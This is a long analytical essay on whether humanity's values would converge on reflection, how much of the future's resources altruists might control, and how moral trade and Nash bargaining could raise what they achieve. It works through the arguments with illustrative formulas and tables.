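This pessimism depends on how strange the truth is and on how long people have to get used to it. Yudkowsky points out that America in 2000 would have horrified people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Many of their descendants grew up without that horror, so they didn't need to be argued out of it. A moral truth that nobody alive today could accept might therefore guide people several generations later, as long as nobody makes the main decisions before then.

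A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum post suggested that values might converge through the influence of the few people who try to find out what is good. Most people follow the morality of polite society, but the few could have a weak but steady influence that changes everyone else's views over many generations. Moorhouse replied that other views might spread more easily than true ones, even among people who reason very well. The commenter thought that the few could still make some progress unless being true made a view less likely to spread. That could happen if the truth were extremely complicated, but then a simpler approximation, such as total utilitarianism, might spread instead. On a linear view with fat-tailed value, though, an approximation may not be good enough.

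### If there are none

Antirealists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. The essay concentrates on subjectivism, the view that moral claims depend on the attitudes of the person making them. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if I prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean that everyone else came to share my present preferences. But people's present preferences differ, if only because each person especially wants to avoid starving themselves, so convergence can't be accurate for everyone at once.

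On a more plausible version, what is good, for a given person, is what she would value after idealisation. Convergence is then possible if everyone's idealisation leads to the same values, and philosophers have long hoped for something like this. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. In 1989 David Lewis suggested that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible, though he didn't assume that everyone has the same dispositions. Smith went furthest, arguing in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we have reason to do what our fully rational selves would want us to do, and that all fully rational people would want the same.

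Moorhouse and MacAskill object that anyone who doubts objective morality should also doubt that there is one objectively correct way to idealise. They ask why someone who rejects a supposedly correct procedure should follow it rather than the one she prefers. Smith's defenders can answer that rules of reasoning are less mysterious than moral facts. We can criticise Francene for her circular preferences without believing that any city is objectively best. But rules like this are weak, because, as Carlsmith notes, we can imagine a perfectly consistent agent who wants as much suffering as possible.

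Smith's theory also doesn't give us a separate reason to expect agreement. He thinks that moral facts of the kind we normally assume exist only if fully rational people would agree, and his evidence that they would is the record of moral debate so far.

### The two utilitarians

Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement on a moral theory would still leave many "free parameters", details that the theory doesn't settle. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. To fill galaxies with pleasure, they would still have to decide exactly what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. One might choose enormous minds in serene contemplation, and the other vast numbers of small minds in brief ecstasy. If each thinks the other's choice is a hundredth as good for the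 same resources, each will consider a universe designed by the other almost worthless.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that shared human preferences are little help with such a choice, because computers could support an immense range of experiences that no human has had. They compare reaching agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Science could show which structures produce a given experience. If the strength of a pleasure is a real quantity, two utilitarians who both want as much of it as possible could in principle measure it, and neither would need to believe in objective values. The example is strong only if pleasures such as serenity and ecstasy differ in kind and don't lie on a single scale. The two utilitarians would then have to decide how much serenity is worth a given amount of ecstasy, and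 no measurement would tell them.

People who aren't classical utilitarians have more parameters to set. They need a precise theory of wellbeing. They also have to decide whether anything else matters, such as beauty or nature, and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. If they think value levels off, they need to know how fast, and whether to subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling.

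### Choosing how to reflect

Reflection requires choices about how to reflect. When an intuition conflicts with a simple principle, a person has to decide which to give up, and two people who start with identical views may decide differently. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure for reflection and finds problems with all of them.

One option is to give everybody the same treatment, such as full information, whatever they think of it. But a person can't work out from facts alone how to choose between two things she wants for their own sake. The order in which she learns the facts may also change where she ends up. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether her idealisation should include reading it. Reading it would convince her that it had opened her eyes, but if she doesn't read it,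 she will think it would have brainwashed her.

She could instead use whatever procedure she now favours, but she may be torn between several, and she may later think she chose badly. The remaining option is to ask which procedure her idealised self would favour, which is circular because she needs a procedure to find out who her idealised self is. Requiring the idealised self to approve of the procedure that produced it doesn't help, since a brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

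Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. It says the patterns are a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or its values have gone wrong.

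He concludes that no hypothetical self has the authority to settle what he should value. His possible selves are advisers, and he has to decide how far to trust them. If he is right, there may not yet be a fact about whether two people's idealised values match, because those values are not definite enough. He allows that there may still be patterns, since hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats. As in Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement is easier to find on what to avoid than on what to build.

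### How similar two people's values have to be

In later essays, Carlsmith asks whether humans would be any safer with each other's values than with a machine's. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky's argument for the fragility of value is not specific to machines. Two measures that agree closely in ordinary cases can diverge at the extremes, so two people with similar values might want very different universes if either could shape one completely.

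Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, describes a momentum towards trusting fewer and fewer agents, including humans, to reshape the universe according to the values they would reach on reflection. He thinks people can dispute how much mistrust each case deserves. He also compares the problem to the familiar one of balancing power between people who want different things.

A simple model shows when small differences matter. Suppose two people each rate every possible use of resources, and their ratings are lognormally distributed, as in the earlier table on fat tails. The first person chooses a use at her own 99.99th percentile. The table below shows what that use is typically worth to the second person, as a share of what a use at his own 99.99th percentile is worth to him. The correlation is between the logarithms of their ratings.

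| Value at the 84th percentile, compared with the median | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 1.6 times | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 2.7 times | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The entries come from the formula e^(−s(1 − r)z), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of value, r is the correlation, and z is 3.72, the number of standard deviations above the mean at the 99.99th percentile. With a correlation of 0.9, either person's choice is mostly great for the other in every row, so values can be fairly fragile without every difference between them being disastrous.

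The result is less reassuring if people search harder. If the first person picks the best of 10²⁰ possible uses, z rises to about 9.3. In the bottom row, her choice is then worth only about 0.4 to someone whose ratings correlate with hers at 0.9. The model also assumes that the correlation is as strong among the most extreme uses as among ordinary ones, which Carlsmith's argument gives reason to doubt.

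### Convergence among humans only

Anyone who finds realism confusing can drop the word and ask directly which beings would agree after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish three possibilities, all of which assume good conditions for reflection:

- Beings that start with different preferences hardly ever converge, even if they are all human.
- Humans generally converge with each other, but not with aliens or AIs.
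- A reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs all converge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the middle view, which many people hold, is less plausible than either of the others. If the target is very narrow, a common human starting point isn't enough to bring everyone to it. Something else would have to lead people there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or a quality in good experiences that convinces whoever has them that they are good. But aliens and AIs could respond to the same arguments, and perhaps have the same experiences, so the reasons for expecting humans to agree would also be reasons for expecting wider agreement. Without anything of this kind, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect human values to diverge.

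Another comment on the forum post helps to show why a pull matters. If reflection is a random walk, the typical distance between two people who start together grows with the square root of time. After each has taken 10,000 steps of equal length in random directions, they will typically be about 141 steps apart. But if both people also move a tenth of the way towards the same point before each step, the typical distance between them will never exceed about 3.2 steps, however long they walk. In the long run, even a weak pull therefore matters more than the starting point, as long as it draws everyone to the same place.

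A defender of the middle view can reply that human nature is itself such a pull. In Yudkowsky's account, human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and people take them so much for granted that they forget other minds might lack them. He thinks simple moral commandments make sense only to a listener who is already human. These drives set the starting point and also affect which arguments people later find convincing and which experiences they enjoy. An alien with other drives would feel a different pull. Firth's ideal observer is consistent with this view, since he required it to be an otherwise normal human being.

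Even if something about the world leads reflective minds toward the same values, it might affect only some minds. If someone can learn that pleasure is good only by feeling it, an AI that feels nothing will never learn this. But the divide would then be between conscious and unconscious beings, and many aliens might be conscious too.

The table suggests that the middle view doesn't depend on finely tuned correlations. In its bottom row, one person's best choice is mostly great for the other if their correlation is above about 0.81. If humans have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with aliens, humans converge with each other but not with aliens. With the more intense search, the required correlation rises to about 0.93, so humans no longer converge with each other either. The middle view is therefore harder to defend as the target gets smaller. This supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's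 conclusion about fussy views but doesn't show that it holds for every view.

Defenders also have to explain why agreement should extend to all humans but no further. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention narrower versions of the view, in which people converge only with others who share their nation, religion or moral outlook. If similar starting points produce agreement, people within these groups should be even more likely to agree. The best reply is probably that reflection can undo what people have learned from a religion more easily than what they have inherited from evolution. But people who can redesign their own minds may be able to undo both.

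Someone who wants to estimate the probability of broad convergence can consider the realist and antirealist cases separately. Suppose she gives 40% credence to there being moral truths that reflection could discover. If such truths exist, she thinks there is a 50% chance that most people with power will come to believe them, and then a 30% chance that these people will act on them. This contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points. If there are no such truths, she thinks there is a 5% chance that most people's reflected values will be close enough to her own, and then a 70% chance that they will act on those values. This adds 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.7, or about 2 points, for a total of about 8%. These numbers are only illustrative. With them, doubling the 30% would add 6 points and doubling the 5% would add only about 2, so she should think hardest about whether people would act on moral truths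 they had come to believe.

She should also check what she means by 30%. In the calculation, it is the chance that nearly all the people with power act on the truth. She may instead expect about 30% of them to act on it and the rest to carry on as before. In that case there would be no broad convergence, but a large minority would still use whatever resources they controlled to pursue the right goals.

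## Estimating how much altruists will control

If only a minority come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, the value of the future depends largely on how much that minority owns. In this section, altruists are people who use their resources for what is in fact best overall, which excludes people who work selflessly for a mistaken ideal. We have two main reasons to expect altruists' share to grow. People who care about the distant future may save more and so end up owning more, and people who become rich enough may run out of things to buy for themselves and use the rest altruistically.

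### Why selection might favour patience

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued that many people are wrong to expect competition to strip away empathy over time and leave only self-interest. Anyone with plans for the future, whatever they are, has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. She will compete for resources now and use them to make people happy later, because if she started with happiness, he would take everything.

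History doesn't look like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so evolution gave them short-sighted drives that happen to make them spread. People also can't pass on their values reliably. Children form their own, and a long-lived foundation must hire new staff, whose opinions slowly pull its values back towards those of the general population. Both limits would weaken if people could build organisations or machines that plan far ahead and keep the values they started with.

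Selection would then favour patience. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own most of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, or use their political power to shape the government of the next century instead of winning victories today. Christiano expects preferences about one's own fate to die out eventually, a trend he calls "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

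We can calculate how long this would take. If patient people own a share s of all wealth, and their wealth grows faster than everyone else's by g a year, they own half after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / g years.

If patient people start with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, they will own half of it after ln(99)/0.01, or about 460 years. Starting with 0.01% only doubles the time, to about 920 years, while starting with 1% and a five-point advantage shortens it to 92. But after fifty years with a one-point advantage, patient people who started with 1% still own only 1.6%. If people settle the most important questions within decades, patience will have made little difference by then.

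The formula also assumes that patient people never stop saving, that their heirs are equally patient, and that nobody taxes or seizes the fortune. Each assumption becomes harder to believe over four or five centuries.

### What a small share could achieve

Patience helps only if patient people want good things. Christiano says he is poorly placed to judge this, because he knows mostly academics and intellectuals. He has noticed that people are more public-spirited when they think about the far future than when they think about next week, even when nobody will hold them to it. Most of them approve of acting on the values they would have after reflection. Even those who care mainly about their family or nation respond to fairness, and he sees wanting one's own group to flourish as only a modest distortion of wanting people to flourish.

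He therefore expects that, if bargaining succeeds, a future shaped by humanity's mixture of long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. This estimate is more optimistic than the example of the two utilitarians, who each thought the other's ideal universe was almost worthless.

Christiano also thinks that altruists would create most of the future's value even with only 1% of the resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure those people can be happy. Machines that experience nothing might take over nearly all the resources, or the world might fill with minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Self-interest wouldn't lead such minds to change themselves. Future minds would be happy only if productive minds were always happy, which Christiano finds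 implausible, or if somebody deliberately made them happy.

The 1% and the factor of 10 can't both apply to the same comparison. Suppose altruists use their share s of resources perfectly, and everyone else achieves a fraction v of what their resources could achieve. On a linear view, the future then achieves s + (1 − s)v of the best possible value. The table gives this total, with the altruists' part in brackets.

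| Altruists' share of resources | Others achieve 0.1 | Others achieve 0.01 | Others achieve 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 (9%) | 0.020 (50%) | 0.011 (91%) |
| 10% | 0.190 (53%) | 0.109 (92%) | 0.101 (99%) |
| 50% | 0.550 (91%) | 0.505 (99%) | 0.501 (99.9%) |

Altruists with 1% of the resources create most of the value only if everyone else uses the other 99% less than about a hundredth as well. Purely selfish uses, which Christiano has in mind here, may meet that condition, but the mixture of long-term preferences that he thinks is a tenth as good as his own doesn't.

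The 1% claim also doesn't imply that the future will be good. In the top right cell, altruists are responsible for 91% of the value, but the future achieves only about 1% of the value it could have. Without trade, altruists would need nearly half the resources for a mostly great future, unless other people also use theirs fairly well.

### Carrying instructions to distant galaxies

Altruists who start with a large share of resources could still lose it in a race to settle space if people who care only about expanding can travel faster. In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that the difference in speed would be negligible. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible.

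The fastest way to spread is probably to send probes that build copies of themselves at each stop and launch them onwards. Each probe would need an AI program, star maps and a vast library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Shulman estimated that instructions to start producing happy lives later on might add one part in a billion to this data. Because stored data is only a small part of a probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is much less than the random delays from meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars.

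The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light years out of reach, so the race ends before this handicap becomes decisive, as even a一small handicap would in an endless race. The Eudaimonians can also match the Locusts' wastefulness for as long as it helps them compete. Both might take whole solar systems apart to gain a little speed. As unclaimed space runs out, speed matters less, and the Eudaimonians can turn to their original purpose. Digital copies can check each other for errors, so the Eudaimonians' instructions should survive the journey much better than genes would.

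Robin Hanson agreed in the comments that a civilisation with a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of the resources not used up in the race to expand. But it would have to compete as hard as its rivals, and leave its settlements' resources unspent until those settlements were too far behind the frontier to help. He said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Someone pointed out in reply that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

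Another commenter doubted that anyone would include the instructions, since happy lives billions of light years away wouldn't benefit the builders. Shulman answered that launching the first probes would take an enormous effort, and that it would be hard to rally people behind a machine that only copied itself. The commenter also worried about the resources needed to defend settled systems. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders, and that a civilisation under threat could at least use up its resources quickly on things it valued.

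If Shulman is right, altruists can keep the share they start with, but the race won't increase it. An even split with the Locusts would be half as good as a universe with only Eudaimonians. If the Eudaimonians launched 1% of the probes, they would end up with about 1% of the galaxies. Of the two arguments, therefore, only Christiano's gives altruists a reason to expect a larger share than they have now.

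### Futures that nobody chooses

Both arguments depend on people's values staying the same while they compete. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what happens if competition changes those values too. He calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

Agriculture is his main historical example. The same land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Hunter-gatherers who loved their way of life could in theory have followed something like Shulman's plan, farming until their land was safe and then returning to hunting. But by then their descendants would have grown up as farmers and might not have wanted to go back.

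Digital minds could change much faster. If they can copy and modify themselves, those that concentrate best or care most about their work will multiply, and traits that don't help them compete may disappear. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom warned that evolution could go on producing complex, intelligent beings while eliminating everything we care about. In a later, more extreme version of this scenario, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

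Assadi thinks competition may turn out to be stronger than recent history suggests. Most societies now live far above subsistence, so they can keep habits that make them less competitive. Technology also changes too fast for selection to favour the institutions best suited to it. If growth and invention eventually slow down, neither of these protections from competition will last.

He names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. States or other groups could agree among themselves not to use them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

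P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who put the three conditions at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, but argues that a person needs to be very confident that at least one of the conditions is false to dismiss the possibility.

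Shulman's plan relies on the last condition. A civilisation can stop racing and spend its resources once it can hold what it has. Assadi accepts that this might work, but he isn't sure people would give up so much present consumption for benefits so far away. He also thinks advanced AI could help a civilisation preserve its values, because digital systems need not age or die, and their owners might be able to reset any whose values drifted.

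How well Christiano's argument survives this depends on timing. One commenter said Christiano had assumed that people would build long-range planners with stable values before much more evolution occurred, and that these planners could compete with less careful rivals. Christiano agreed that he hadn't dealt with the transition to machine intelligence, when values might change in important ways. He thought humanity would probably manage the transition, with a probability between 50% and 90%.

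In April 2026, a reader who questioned Moorhouse was more pessimistic. The reader argued that people will be able to redesign themselves and their descendants, and that evolutionary pressure will select what those descendants believe. The reader concluded that future humans will be very different from us, so we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse replied that people can still coherently expect a good future for several reasons. They might trust whatever processes guide the future to find what is really valuable, or to resemble their own idealised reflection. They might want only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant. Or other groups might have to give up very little to provide what they want. He thought the essays made these positions look less secure than they first appear, but he didn't think they were hopeless.

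The objection also doesn't distinguish chosen changes from unchosen ones. On Christiano's account, the ability to design one's descendants finally lets patient people pass on their values intact. Only the selection of beliefs is unintended. Even if descendants with unfamiliar values achieved very little of what was possible, the average would be neutral only if the harm they did cancelled out the good.

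### Patient people with terrible goals

Christiano's case depends on patient people having broadly similar values, and Crawford disputes this in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024). Religious fundamentalists, Nazis and ethnic supremacists also care strongly about the future. Crawford uses a standard equation from evolutionary game theory to model how groups spread:

rate of change of a group's share = share × (the group's rate of spread − the average rate).

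Crawford calls patient people with good values "aligned longtermists", and starts them at 1% of the population. Everybody else cares only about the short term and spreads at a rate of 1. If the aligned longtermists' rate is 1.5, they make up about 10% of the population after five years and 60% after ten. If it is 1.1, Crawford says they reach 5% within seven years, but his equation gives between sixteen and seventeen years. The rates are illustrative, and he notes that each step could just as well be a decade as a year.

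Adding one group of fanatics, who start at only 0.2% of the population but have a rate of 1.8, changes the outcome. The aligned longtermists' share peaks at about 20% after eight steps, when the fanatics already make up half the population, and falls back to about 1% by the twentieth step.

Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread fastest forever. But he thinks it is just as implausible that people with good values would always spread faster than every fanatical group. The outcome depends on each group's average rate over the long run. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine have a rate of 0.8. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the aligned longtermists, whose rate is a steady 1.5. The longtermists still come to outnumber the fanatics, because each fanatical group averages only 0.92. Fanaticism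 has tended to spread in times of fear and crisis, so a more stable world should favour Christiano's side.

Crawford finds reasons why altruists could have more or less influence than their share of the population. People who reason carefully and cooperate should be better at getting what they want. But fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents, so they don't need many followers.

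Crawford also doubts that patient people with good values would have more influence than people who care only about the short term. Those who take the future seriously know how much is at stake, how little they can predict, and how wrong their values may be, so they hesitate to do anything drastic or irreversible. Short-term thinkers have no such worries, and they can change the long-term future without meaning to. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. This objection is weaker against influence gained by saving than against influence gained by acting boldly, since a cautious person can invest for centuries without doing anything drastic. But if the first settlers claim most of the reachable stars, boldness could matter more than savings.

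Crawford thinks that even complete control by altruists might not be enough to make the future good. Aligned longtermists could fail to give an AI their values, or succeed and later realise that those values were mistaken. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good. His examples make Christiano's confidence hard to justify, but they don't show that altruists will lose. Anyone who still needs a number could give a wide range for the altruists' share and avoid estimates that depend on one group keeping its advantage for centuries.

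### Whether the very rich would give their money away

Extreme wealth might also increase altruists' influence by making ordinary people more altruistic. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that whoever makes society's decisions after advanced AI arrives could be millions or billions of times richer than people today. Most people want some things for themselves and care at least a little about others. Because a second house adds less to someone's life than the first, while saving a second child matters as much as saving the first, people this rich might spend a larger share of their wealth on others.

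Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(c) + g/10, where c is what she spends on herself in a year and g is what she gives away, both in millions of dollars. An extra million adds about 1/c if she spends it on herself and 1/10 if she gives it away, so she keeps the first $10 million and gives away the rest. The next table compares her with two other people. One has selfish and altruistic wants that level off at the same rate, with altruism getting 6% of the weight. The other has the same preferences as she does, plus a selfish want that never levels off and is slightly stronger than the altruism.

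| Yearly budget | Only selfish wants level off | Both level off equally | One selfish want never levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% given | 6% given | 0% given |
| $20 million | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| $1 trillion | 99.999% | 6% | 0% |

Wants like the one in the last column are easy to imagine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Others might want ever more shrines to themselves, or a larger galactic art installation than a rival has. As a person's fortune grows, they will eventually spend nearly all of it on the wants whose satisfaction levels off most slowly, and those may be selfish or ideological. Assadi adds that how satisfaction levels off with wealth is a contingent fact about modern human psychology and could change.

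Today's billionaires provide a rough test. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at about $16 trillion, close to the $16.1 trillion Fortune (2025) reported from the Forbes list. A real return of 5% would give them $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. They donate about $50 billion a year, which is roughly 6% of that income and 0.3% of their wealth.

By 2026 the total had risen to $20.1 trillion, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List*, so the same 5% return would be about $1 trillion. If giving has stayed at $50 billion, it has fallen to about 5% of the return, and it would have to reach $63 billion to restore the old ratio. Bernama's *Global Billionaire Wealth Tops US$20 Trillion as Forbes List Hits Record 3,428* (2026) reports that the total actually rose by $4 trillion that year, partly because about 400 new people joined the list. Donations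 of $50 billion are little more than 1% of that increase.

These figures are consistent with the argument from abundance. The 3,428 people on the 2026 list have an average fortune of about $5.9 billion, which yields $293 million a year at a 5% return. If they give away 5% of that income, they still fit the model in the table's first column, except that they keep roughly the first $280 million instead of the first $10 million. Under this model, they would give away 99% of their income if it were a hundred times larger.

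A better test is whether people give a larger share as they get richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill report very little correlation between wealth and the share people give, and say that the correlation may even be negative within rich countries. This fits the middle column best. But annual donations may leave out much of what billionaires intend to give at death, and a patient altruist who was investing everything to give more later would look selfish in these statistics. Current donations are therefore only modest evidence against the argument from abundance, which implies high giving by the very rich, or against Christiano's argument, which implies low giving now by some of the people who will eventually do the most good.

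### Whether self-interest could be enough

A good future may not require altruists. Hardly anyone in history tried to make the whole world rich, yet the world became far richer as people traded for their own benefit. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and the baker's regard for their own interest. If people who sought their own good also produced the best overall outcome, it would hardly matter how much altruists controlled.

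On an easygoing liberal view, this could well happen. On a linear view, easily satisfied self-interest falls far short. Suppose ten billion people each make one star system as good as common-sense utopia and leave the other stars they own unused, because they have no selfish reason to fill them with other people's happy lives. With 10²² reachable stars, they achieve a trillionth of the possible value.

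Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one combination of views that would bring self-interest and the overall good closer together. If wellbeing is all that matters, and people who have a good experience can tell directly that it is good, they may all come to pursue the same excellent experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this has some merit but that no one should be confident in it. The best experiences might also be possible only for minds very different from ours, much as a bat can't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Someone who wanted those experiences to exist would have to create another being to enjoy them, and she would have no self-interested reason to do so.

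Selfish people may also do harm, for example by creating digital servants whose lives are bad. Nature and beauty may have value that doesn't benefit anyone in particular, so nobody would protect that value out of self-interest. And people may not pursue their own good. If wellbeing consists only of pleasure, the best thing for a person might be to become a machine for producing it, but most people would refuse.

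Whatever future people want, they will probably acquire knowledge and build complex things to get it, and these may be valuable in themselves. Such goods make a selfish future better, but they don't bring it close to the best, because people acquire far less of something when they want it only as a means. Someone who buys books in order to be well-read, for example, will end up with far fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible.

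The selfish wants that never level off may stop the rich from becoming altruists, but satisfying some of them would produce much of what an altruist wants. A woman who wanted as many blissful copies of herself as possible would fill her galaxies with happy lives. A total utilitarian might value that highly, while someone who thinks variety matters would see mostly wasted repetition. A man who collected galaxies just to own them would achieve nothing on either view. Anyone who expects such people to own most of the universe therefore needs to ask what they would do with it before setting v, the fraction that non-altruists achieve, close to zero.

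## Working out what trade and compromise can add

Altruists who own a tenth of all resources may get much more than a tenth of what they want by trading. Other owners may care very little about some of the things altruists prize, such as distant galaxies, and may give them up for little in return. Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if few possible futures count as mostly great, such trades are the most likely way to reach one. How much trade adds depends on what each side wants and what it could get without a deal. In simple cases, we can calculate the gain.

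### Trading with people who hold other moral views

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two friends who each wish the other would do more good. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. She offers to give 1% of her income to poverty charities if he stops eating meat, and he accepts. Paul gives up a small convenience and sees several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

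This is moral trade, an exchange that makes the world better according to each side's own moral view. Ord defines it more broadly, as any trade that differences in moral views make possible. That definition would also cover Victoria paying a stranger to give up meat, although the stranger gains only money.

Even direct opponents can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both like. They can still agree if both are somewhat overconfident about their own side. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the original donations as worth $500 to their own cause. Each will then prefer the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as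 much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

Sometimes two sides can't agree on any fixed arrangement but would both accept a lottery. Suppose two people can work on separate projects, which each scores at 10, or work together on one. Each scores joint work on their own project at 25 and on the other's at 9. Neither will simply join the other's project, but tossing a coin to choose the project gives each an expected score of 17.

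### Dividing the gains

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. If they fight for total control with equal chances of winning, each side can expect 50 points out of 100. But the ecologists care more about the variety of species and the large animals than about the number of insects. So if the welfarists removed 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, each side might get about 60 points for certain. When several deals would benefit both sides, we need some way to predict which one they will reach.

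The 50 points are the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over it:

(A's value − A's disagreement value) × (B's value − B's disagreement value).

If we multiply the gains rather than add them, we don't have to decide how one side's points compare with the other's. If we scored B out of 1,000 instead of 100, every product would be ten times larger and the same deal would still win. In *Compromise by “multimatum”*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) instead put both parties' preferences on a common scale. They prove that two people can reach the resulting compromise by taking turns to propose sets of options from which the other must choose.

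Under Nash's rule, power matters because it changes the disagreement point, which is what each side expects to get by fighting. Tomasik supposes that if the welfarists get x points, the ecologists can get at most 100 − x²/100. If each side is equally likely to win a fight, the rule gives the welfarists about 61 points and the ecologists 63. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the disagreement point moves to 20 and 80, and the deal to about 33 and 89. Both sides still get more than they would expect from fighting.

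### Three bargains with an owner of 90%

Suppose A holds 90% of every kind of resource and B, which has a linear view, holds 10%. We score each side from 0 to 1, where 1 is what it would achieve if it controlled everything. Without a deal, A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.1. If B's view is correct and A's own projects are worthless on that view, B's score is also the share of the best feasible value that the future achieves.

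In one case, the two sides want resources in different places. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a majority that turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while total utilitarians settle all the other galaxies. Suppose A puts 0.9 of its value on nearby resources and 0.1 on distant ones, and nearby resources are a negligible share of the total. B gives up its nearby resources, and A keeps a fraction x of the distant ones.

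- A's value is 0.9 + 0.1x, a gain of 0.1x.
- B's value is 1 − x, a gain of 0.9 − x.
- The product, 0.1x(0.9 − x), is largest at x = 0.45.

A ends up with all the nearby resources and 45% of the distant ones, and its score rises from 0.9 to 0.945. B ends up with 55% of the distant resources, which is enough for a mostly great future if B is right.

Suppose both sides value resources linearly and want incompatible things. In Tomasik's example, one wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as many staples. If A gets a share x of all resources, its gain is x − 0.9 and B's is 0.9 − x. The gains add up to zero, so no deal benefits both, and B stays at 10%. A peaceful 90/10 split is no better for them than a fight, unless fighting uses up resources, because A values 90% for certain the same as a 90% chance of everything.

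Two linear views can still gain from a hybrid good, a use of resources that both views value. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example is a society whose members are very blissful, which satisfies hedonists, and very wise, which satisfies people who think wisdom matters most. Suppose the hybrid gives each side a fraction h of the value of its ideal use. If the parties devote a fraction y of all resources to the hybrid and A puts the rest to its ideal use, A's value is 1 − (1 − h)y and B's is hy.

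With h = 0.6, A gains 0.1 − 0.4y and B gains 0.6y − 0.1. The product of these gains is zero at y = 1/4 and y = 1/6, and largest halfway between, at y = 5/24. B's value is then 0.6 × 5/24, or 0.125. With h = 0.9, the gains are 0.1 − 0.1y and 0.9y − 0.1, the product is largest at y = 5/9, and B's value is 0.5.

| Case | Most that A would concede to B | B after the deal | A after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
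| Different locations | 100% | 55% | 94.5% |
| Incompatible linear aims | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Hybrid worth 60% of each ideal | 15% | 12.5% | 91.7% |
| Hybrid worth 90% of each ideal | 90% | 50% | 94.4% |

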